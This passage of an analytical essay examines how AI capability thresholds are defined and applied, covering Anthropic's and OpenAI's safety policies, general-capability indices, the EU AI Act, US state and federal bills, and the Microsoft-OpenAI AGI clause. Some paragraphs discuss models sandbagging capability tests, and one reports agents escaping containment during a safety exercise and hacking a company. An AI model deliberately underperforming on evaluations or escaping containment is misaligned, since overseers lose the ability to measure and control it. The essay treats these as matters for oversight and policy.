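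The threshold of 2 lies inside that range, so whether Anthropic had crossed it depended partly on how the analysts chose to combine the scores. The inspector had the same problem with mathematics and planning. Anthropic's August report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not.

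On 9 November, Anthropic published its assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold. The next day, it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research. It makes sense for a safety rule to count expectations, since benchmarks can reveal faster progress only after the research that produced it, but outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen.

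Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must speed up researchers' labour by much more than a factor of two before the overall pace of progress doubles. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the required speedup in labour is the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra's rough estimate is ten times. The number depends heavily on the assumptions, but the argument is a good reason to set a lower threshold that takes effect earlier.

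### What an index of progress can and cannot detect

Faster growth on an index does not show what caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index accelerated by about 90 per cent in 2024, which coincided with the rise of reasoning models. That is nearly a doubling, but few people would attribute it to AI doing AI research. Anthropic's second condition exists to exclude cases like this. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the recent acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of that acceleration to AI assistance, but the detailed reasons are redacted.

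Lewis objected to general indices on the grounds that benchmark results cannot show whether the steps on the scale are equal. Anthropic's definition of doubling as two ordinary years' progress in a single year partly avoids this problem. If the level that models would have reached after two ordinary years were known, the order of the levels would be enough to tell whether the real models reached it in one. But nobody can observe those two ordinary years, so someone has to extrapolate them.

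Suppose the best model's index rises from 130 to 140 in one ordinary year and to 150 in the next, and then jumps to 170 in a single year. At 10 points a year, that jump is two years' progress. On a scale that doubles with every 10 points of the index, 130, 140, 150 and 170 become 1, 2, 4 and 16. If we extrapolate the latest ordinary gain of 2 points a year, the jump of 12 points is six years' progress. If we expect the numbers to keep doubling each year, it is still two. The policy's example favours the second approach. In it, ordinary progress multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year, and doubled progress multiplies it by 81. That is a reasonable convention, and stating it in advance makes it harder to choose whichever scale gives the preferred answer.

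The factor of 2 is a convention. OpenAI uses a factor of 5 for a similar danger, and neither company has shown that anything special happens at its number. Anthropic's third condition is a better candidate for a natural break, because it is meant to mark the point at which AI progress starts to speed up further progress. As with Toner's example of fully automated AI research, such a break could exist even if general intelligence were not a natural kind.

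### One general trigger

An essentialist might replace these separate thresholds with a single one. If one property explains all of a system's abilities, then its ability to design a virus should rise with its ability to prove theorems. A company could measure that property and apply every safeguard once it reached a certain level. This would take little effort and would cover dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

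What counts most against this proposal is that a safety rule needs more than a general tendency for abilities to rise together. Suppose that a general index and a dangerous ability both follow a bell curve across models, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that danger begins when the ability reaches 1.5. Suppose also that the two are jointly normal, with a correlation of r. Among models with an index of x, the dangerous ability then has

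average = rx and standard deviation = √(1 − r²)

For a model with an index of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.9, the average is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.44. The danger line is then 2.4 standard deviations above the average, so the model has about a 0.8 per cent chance of being over it. With a correlation of 0.6, the average falls to 0.3 but the standard deviation rises to 0.8. The line is then only 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the chance is 6.7 per cent. The table gives the chance for other values of the index.

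| Index | Over the line if correlation is 0.9 | Over the line if correlation is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 6.7% |
| 1.0 | 8.4% | 13.0% |
| 1.5 | 36.5% | 22.7% |
| 2.0 | 75.4% | 35.4% |

If the correlation is 0.6, a model with an index of 0.5 has a 6.7 per cent chance of being over the line. A model picked at random has the same chance, so learning the index doesn't change the inspector's estimate. Even a model with an index of 2, which only about one model in 44 exceeds, would be more likely to be under the line than over it.

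An essentialist can answer that the index measures the underlying property imperfectly, and that a better index would correlate more strongly with danger. That may be true, but Spearman thought that each ability also depended partly on something specific to it, not only on general intelligence. A company that trained a model on millions of software vulnerabilities could raise the model's hacking ability far above what its general ability would predict.

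### How closely do danger and general ability go together?

Language models' general capabilities correlate strongly with their hazardous knowledge. In 2024 Richard Ren and his colleagues compared dozens of models and found that those that did better on ordinary benchmarks also tended to score higher on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. An essentialist would expect this correlation, but we should also expect it if larger models simply remember more of the internet, including material about pathogens.

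The link is also easy to break. Nathaniel Li and his colleagues, who created the test, used a method called unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from a small model. Its score on the biology questions fell from about 64 to 31 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Its score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell only from 58 to 57 per cent, so a general index would hardly have changed.

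In that case the index would cause a false alarm, because the model would be less dangerous than its general ability suggested. Specialised training in a dangerous subject would cause the opposite error, which is worse because an inspector who relied on the index would miss a dangerous model. She should therefore give less weight to a high correlation among past models if a developer has altered one particular ability in a way that earlier developers did not.

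Knowledge is also only part of what makes a system dangerous. Someone who can answer every question about a pathogen may still be unable to grow it, and a model that can name a type of software flaw may be unable to find one in a real network. Anthropic's higher weapons threshold covers the whole process, including design, testing and dissemination. A strong correlation between general ability and hazardous knowledge therefore gives some support to using an index, but it doesn't establish an equally strong correlation with the abilities the thresholds describe.

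### An early warning and a second test

The cluster-kind account supports a more limited use of the index. If abilities usually go together because of some mechanism, a rise in most of them is a reason to check the rest. The inspector would then use the index to decide when to run expensive tests for particular dangers, and the results of those tests would determine whether safeguards apply. Similarly, Anthropic's policy suggests that earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds might trigger less demanding measures.

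The weaker the correlation, the earlier the warning must come. Suppose a company wants to skip the dangerous-ability tests only for models with less than a 1 per cent chance of being over the line. With a correlation of 0.9, it can skip models with an index below about 0.54 and must test about 29 per cent of models. With a correlation of 0.6, it must start testing at an index of about −0.60 and test 73 per cent. The index then saves so little work that the company might as well test every model.

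On this account, the company should also recheck the correlation whenever training methods change, because a new method could alter the mechanism that links the abilities. For example, reasoning models learn largely from tasks whose answers a computer can check, so their programming could improve much faster than their knowledge of laboratory work. If that happened, an old correlation between the two would be misleading.

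A company most needs to know the correlation when it has the least data to estimate it. A new training method begins with one model, and a correlation can't be calculated from one model. Even if ten models trained by the new method showed a correlation of 0.9, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.62 to 0.98, and the table shows how different those two cases are. By the time researchers had enough models to estimate the correlation precisely, people might have been using the first of them for a year.

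The best response is to stop relying on the index until the company has enough data to estimate the new correlation. In the meantime, it can test the first models from any new method directly for every listed danger, whatever their general scores. These tests also provide the domain scores needed for the estimate. They cost more than using the index, but major changes of method are much rarer than new releases.

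### Thresholds defined by harm

On the conventional account, a company should start from the harm it wants to prevent, explain why it drew the line where it did, and name someone responsible for that line. Current policies come closest to this approach. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold covers help to people with basic technical backgrounds because many more people have a science degree than have a weapons specialist's skills. A reader can dispute that reasoning without taking a view on general intelligence.

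The policies also name the people responsible for them, though these people are not always independent. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive make the final decision about whether a risk assessment is adequate. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of companies' policies, found accountability provisions in all twelve policies it covered, but conditions for halting development in only eight.

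A list of harms protects only against dangers that someone has thought of, a gap that a general trigger would not have. OpenAI tries to reduce this gap with a second list of subjects it is still researching, including long-range autonomy, the ability of models to copy themselves, and nuclear risks. That list is useful, but it also covers only dangers that people have already imagined. If a model scores well above earlier models on a general index, the company has a reason to look for new dangers even though it can't say in advance what they are.

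A company may also have an interest in whether it is found to have crossed its own threshold. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI decides for itself whether it has crossed its self-improvement threshold. According to this critique, outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber dangers but not for self-improvement. The critique also complains that OpenAI has not explained how a "superhuman research-scientist" differs from a system that is already superhuman at narrow parts of research. The commentary on Google DeepMind's April update similarly complains that the company's framework relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

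METR's work at Anthropic is a partial answer. METR, an outside group, saw internal data and published a less reassuring conclusion than the company's own, although it could not publish most of the important evidence. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. This requirement does more to ensure that a threshold is applied honestly than a more exact definition would, because someone still has to apply the definition.

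A company can define its thresholds by harm and still use a general index to decide when to test for them. A single general trigger would be harder to combine with these two recommendations, because it is meant to make separate tests unnecessary. The evidence so far does not justify giving up those tests.

### How far a test result generalises

A success on a capability test supports a stronger conclusion than a failure does. If a model finds and exploits an unknown flaw in a well-defended computer system, it has that ability, and we don't need a theory of intelligence to conclude this. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have asked in the right way. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

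A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists it as a subject for research, and Anthropic's policy acknowledges that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. A general index can help expose sandbagging. If a model's index is 2, the correlation is 0.9 and its measured score for a dangerous ability is 0, the score is more than four residual standard deviations below what the index predicts. The developer may have removed the ability, as Li and his colleagues did. If not, the inspector should check whether the test is faulty or the model is sandbagging before she accepts the result.

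Whether a test result extends to other dangers depends on which account is correct. On the essentialist account, an AI's success at hacking is evidence of a property that would also help it design a biological virus. On the cluster-kind account, it is evidence only to the extent that both abilities rely on the same mechanism, and hacking may be closer to ordinary programming than to biology. On the conventional account, the inspector should assume no connection until she has data on both. In practice, she can respond to a success in one area by testing the others sooner, which does little harm if the abilities turn out to be unrelated. Skipping those tests after a failure could do much more harm, because she might miss a dangerous ability.

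OpenAI's statement about cyberattacks shows how a company can allow for this asymmetry. OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that a model had Critical capability, without waiting for proof that it did. A policy that requires safeguards unless the company can rule out danger will cause more false alarms than one that requires them only after danger is proven. When an ability could cause catastrophic harm, a false alarm is usually a better error than a missed danger.

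### The model or the model with its software

A test result also depends on the software around the model, which can store notes, run programs, divide a task into steps or preserve the model's reasoning from one request to the next. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7 per cent with the standard setup to 99.9 per cent with an adapter. If a policy had set a threshold at 90 per cent without specifying the software, Astra would have been below it with the standard setup and above it with the adapter.

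The difference persisted in later models. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard setup and 100 per cent with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent with the standard setup. Claude therefore scored higher when both models used the same setup, but that doesn't establish which would do better if each had a setup designed for it.

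The right setup depends on the purpose of the test. A researcher who wants to compare what two models can do under the same conditions should give them the same software. An inspector who wants to know what a criminal could do with a model should give it the best software a criminal could plausibly build or obtain. OpenAI's description of Critical cyber capability suggests the second approach, because it refers to a model equipped with tools.

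The choice affects general indices too. Suppose a company calculates a model's index with standard software, and someone later writes a program that raises the model's dangerous ability by 0.5 but leaves its index unchanged. In the earlier example, with an index of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.9, the chance that the model is over the line would rise from 0.8 per cent to about 10 per cent. A company that tests a model only at release would miss this increase. To catch it, the company would have to test the model again when better software appeared, even if nobody had retrained it.

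## Generality in law and contracts

Anthropic revised its safety policy several times in 2026. Laws and contracts are harder to change, and a court may have to interpret their wording years later. Most drafters who want to regulate general systems have therefore described generality loosely and added something easier to apply, such as a number, a list of factors or a named decision-maker.

### "Significant generality" in Europe

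The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model, which Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models* quotes, covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The European Union's *Recital 97* bases the definition on a model's "key functional characteristics". The definition therefore concerns what a model can do, whatever the cause, so both an essentialist and a conventionalist could accept it. But it doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range.

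The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) quotes a rough guide from Recital 98 of the Act. A model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of the data. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a simpler test, under which a model counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video.

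The draft had put the line at about 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Both numbers are reasonable translations of the billion-parameter guide. A common approximation for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a short piece of text. A model with a billion parameters needs about 10²² operations to train on 1.7 trillion tokens and 10²³ to train on 17 trillion. The recital requires only "a large amount of data", so it can't settle which number is right.

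Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that the guidelines are not binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They also allow exceptions. For example, the Commission would not treat a model that can only transcribe speech as general-purpose, because that is one narrow job, even though the model produces text and its training might take 10²⁴ operations.

### Is Annex XIII a cluster definition?

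The Act places stricter duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission describes this as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, using the criteria in Annex XIII:

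- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of computation used in training
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without more training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access
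- the number of registered end users

This looks like a cluster definition, because no single criterion is necessary and a model can qualify in many ways. But Boyd also required some mechanism to make the properties occur together, and the annex does not. It lists causes of ability, such as training data, alongside abilities themselves and the number of users. These often occur together, since companies that pay for large training runs want many customers, but a model can easily have one without the others. The Commission could designate both a mediocre chatbot with 50 million users and a far more capable model that only a few hundred laboratories use.

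The inspector would therefore learn little about a model's abilities from its being on the Commission's list. *General-purpose AI model reach as criterion for systemic risk* points out that a widely used model can do harm through its biases even if it is well behind the most capable models. The designated models are grouped by the scale of the harm they might do, so the category resembles "weed" more than "sunflower", which is not a problem for a law about harm.

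The reference to the most advanced models is a bigger problem. It compares a system with its peers, as does the everyday concept of intelligence that Curry describes, so the inspector has no fixed standard to apply. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations partly solves this, because a model above it stays above it unless the threshold is raised.

### Measuring generality for the Commission

The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published six external studies to help regulators apply these rules. One of them, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), proposes a way to decide which models are general-purpose. A paper on the framework, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, suggests scoring a model on the ADeLe scales in four domains: attention, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative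 and logical reasoning. It then combines the four scores into a single measure of generality. The separate scores are useful evidence of breadth, but combining them raises the question of how much weight to give each one, as it did for the inspector with mathematics and planning.

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) derives the weights from data, by applying principal component analysis to benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. The enforcement authority then picks a reference model as the threshold, taking account of law, policy and risk. This sensibly separates a statistical question from a political one. However, the first principal component gives most weight to benchmarks that correlate strongly with the rest. A test of skill with pathogens would get little weight if it correlated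 weakly with the other benchmarks, even if it was the best evidence of danger.

Amendments have since expanded the Act from 113 articles to 119, but according to *Explore the EU AI Act*, the chapter on general-purpose models still has six articles.

### Compute and revenue in three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also combines breadth with compute. It defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training takes more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Developers of frontier models have extra duties, including publishing a safety framework, if they and their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

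New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. The version that takes effect in January 2027 uses revenue of more than $500 million instead. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is similar but will also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

Revenue does not measure intelligence. Two companies could train identical models and have different duties because one also earns revenue from advertising. The test makes more sense as a measure of who can afford to comply, but a new company with rich investors and no customers could train one of the most capable models in the world and still escape the heavier duties.

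SB 53 defines the dangers separately from the models. A catastrophic risk, for example, is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Compute and revenue determine which developers have to look for such risks, so a developer doesn't have to decide first whether its model is generally intelligent. This is much like using a general index to decide when to test for particular dangers.

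### AGI and superintelligence in Congress

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) orders the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee to plan for advanced AI, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". Lawfare confirms that the statute doesn't define the term. An earlier proposal for such a committee, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025), defined AGI as systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Leaving out the definition does little harm here, because the committee only has to study the subject and report by January 2027, and nobody's rights depend on whether a system qualifies as AGI.

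A vague definition matters more in a criminal law. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning artificial superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the term as covering systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so, and systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the sponsors had not yet released the full text, which could be more precise than the summary.

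The first part of this definition doesn't require a system to surpass people. It is close to the standard that Chen and colleagues thought language models had already met in February, so a ban on superintelligence might cover products that millions of people use. The second part describes the danger better, but nobody could safely test whether a system meets it. A developer who risks prison needs to know before training a model whether the model will be legal, and American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to understand.

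The sponsors' announcement also mentioned an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. Congress would not need to define superintelligence to ban companies from releasing systems that do this. According to its summary, the bill already takes a similar approach, since a new agency would supervise the removal of specific abilities, such as resisting shutdown and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

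Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, defines an "advanced" AI system precisely, by 10²⁶ training operations. According to Congress Docket, the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, which Congress would have to approve. The bill's evaluation programme would study a vaguer category, possible superintelligence, which according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* means systems that could act alone for long periods, match or exceed human cognition in most domains and perhaps modify themselves to escape control.

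### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For seven years, billions of dollars depended on the meaning of "AGI" in a private contract. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 in return for rights to its technology, but OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access to anything the board judged to be AGI. According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this condition at the time, because people in the industry thought of AGI as a fantasy.

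The contract became public in 2026 as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. The charter only described a goal, so it didn't have to specify which work counted, but under the contract one side stood to lose a great deal if the other said the goal had been reached.

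The companies later added a test based on money. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI required systems able to generate the maximum profits to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This is absurd as an account of intelligence, because a narrow product could earn that much and a brilliant system might earn nothing if competitors gave theirs away. It was more reasonable as a contract term, since it protected investors from losing access before OpenAI had a system that could repay them. But the companies could still have disagreed about whether a system passed, because the test was about the *ability* to generate profits, which would have to be forecast.

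In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments and Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods, though the research rights would expire after 2030 even without it. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before any declaration, compute thresholds would apply to its models.

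The panel prevented OpenAI from settling the question alone, but its experts still needed a criterion for answering it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* points out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August. An essentialist on the panel might have looked for an underlying capacity, while a conventionalist might have asked what the two companies had meant to achieve, so the two panelists could have voted differently even if they agreed about every test result.

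In April 2026 the companies stopped tying their payments to whether AGI had been reached. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would share revenue with Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032 but lost exclusivity. Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead. Four months later, OpenAI's president said he believed the company had reached AGI, but the payments no longer depended on whether he was right. A date and a cap describe AGI much less well than the charter does, but the companies no longer needed to describe AGI, only to determine who owed what.

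### Why eighteen works

Many countries let people sign binding contracts from the age of 18, though nobody's judgement suddenly improves on that birthday. Without a fixed age, a court might have to assess the maturity of every young person who rented a flat. A fixed age is easy to check on a birth certificate, lets landlords and tenants plan, and leaves officials little room to favour people they like. The drawback is that it stops some sensible 17-year-olds from signing while allowing some reckless 19-year-olds to do so.

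Legal thresholds also vary with their purpose. Americans can vote at 18 but can't buy alcohol until 21, and this difference doesn't mean that one of these ages is the true start of adulthood. Likewise, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations can be above the European threshold and below California's without either legislature having made a factual mistake.

Law can allow exceptions to a sharp line where errors would be serious. In England, a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if a doctor judges that she understands what it involves. The AI Act similarly allows exceptions for models on either side of its threshold for systemic risk.

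So a legal boundary doesn't have to match a natural one. It can still be bad if the measured quantity is a poor guide to what matters, if people can easily manipulate it, or if its relationship to what matters keeps changing. Age does well on all three counts, while training compute does well on some.

### Compute as a proxy

A developer usually knows roughly how much compute a training run will need before it starts, so the law can impose duties before a dangerous model exists. A benchmark can't do this because it needs a model to test. A model also can't evade a compute threshold by deliberately doing badly, as it might on a test of hacking. Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold exempts most universities and small companies without naming them. Compute also correlates with general ability. Kearns argued that the main factor in language models' scores was largely a proxy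 for their size, and larger models generally take more compute to train.

But a proxy for general ability does not reliably measure danger. A small model that specialises in biology may be more useful to someone making a weapon than a much larger one that writes poems. A developer can also keep a model just below the threshold, whereas people cannot control when they turn 18.

Better training methods weaken the proxy further. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued after the AI Act entered into force, then by December 2026, 28 months later, the required compute had halved three and a half times:

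10²⁵ ÷ 2^3.5 ≈ 9 × 10²³

A model could then have the abilities that lawmakers associated with 10²⁵ operations while using less than a tenth of that amount. The threshold would stay fixed while the computation needed to reach those abilities fell each year.

Whether the threshold should fall depends on its purpose. A regulator worried about a fixed danger, such as help with a pathogen, should lower it, because less compute now produces the same ability. But developers keep making larger models, so more of them cross 10²⁵ without being among the most advanced. A regulator who wants to supervise only the leading models should therefore raise the threshold. The AI Act refers both to the most advanced models and to others with an equivalent impact, so the Commission has a reason to move the threshold in either direction.

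A model that reasons at length at run time can do better than the same model answering at once, with no extra training. Counting that computation towards the threshold would hardly help, because each answer uses so little. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce each token, so a chain of reasoning 10,000 tokens long takes about 2 × 10¹⁵. Reaching 10²⁵ would take five billion such answers, yet a single one might contain the plan for an attack. SB 53 counts the compute that developers use for reinforcement learning and other later training, so it covers some of the work of teaching a model to reason, but only tests can show what the model can do when a user lets it think for an hour.

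### Who may move the line

Most of these texts provide some way to change their lines:

| Text | Line | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The legislature, with annual advice from the Department of Technology |
| Hawley's bill | 10²⁶ operations | The Secretary of Energy, with the approval of Congress |
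| Microsoft and OpenAI's 2025 agreement | AGI | The two companies, by renegotiating |

If general intelligence had an essence, legislators could leave its definition to scientists, as they leave the definition of gold to chemists. The best reason to revise the legal threshold would be that scientists had found a better way to detect the underlying property. Once inspectors could measure that property directly, they would no longer need compute as a proxy. A system would be borderline only because nobody had examined it thoroughly enough, so the law should give it a provisional status and require more tests. Legislators would still have to decide what to do about systems that had the property.

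A drafter who accepted the cluster-kind account would keep a presumption and a list of factors but limit the list to abilities that correlate. She would want a scientific panel to check whether the correlations still held for each new generation of models. If programming ability stopped predicting skill at planning, the panel could recommend testing the two separately. Some systems would have only half the abilities in the cluster, and research could not classify them however much they were tested, so someone would need the authority to decide and a duty to give reasons.

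On the conventional account, elected legislators should choose the harm to prevent and how many false alarms to accept. An agency could then adjust the threshold as technology changed, but not the law's purpose. The relevant evidence would be about accidents, near misses and the cost of complying, rather than the nature of intelligence. A system just below the threshold would not be covered unless the law gave somebody the power to include it. Developers would need clear notice of any change and a right of appeal, particularly if they could go to prison for a mistake.

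This account fits the existing laws best, and a legislature can act on it without deciding whether it is true. A discovery about general intelligence could later give the agency a better measure. Until then, how often the threshold is reviewed may matter more than its initial value. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a threshold that was right when it was set will be too high by a factor of about 2.8 after one year and about 23 after three.
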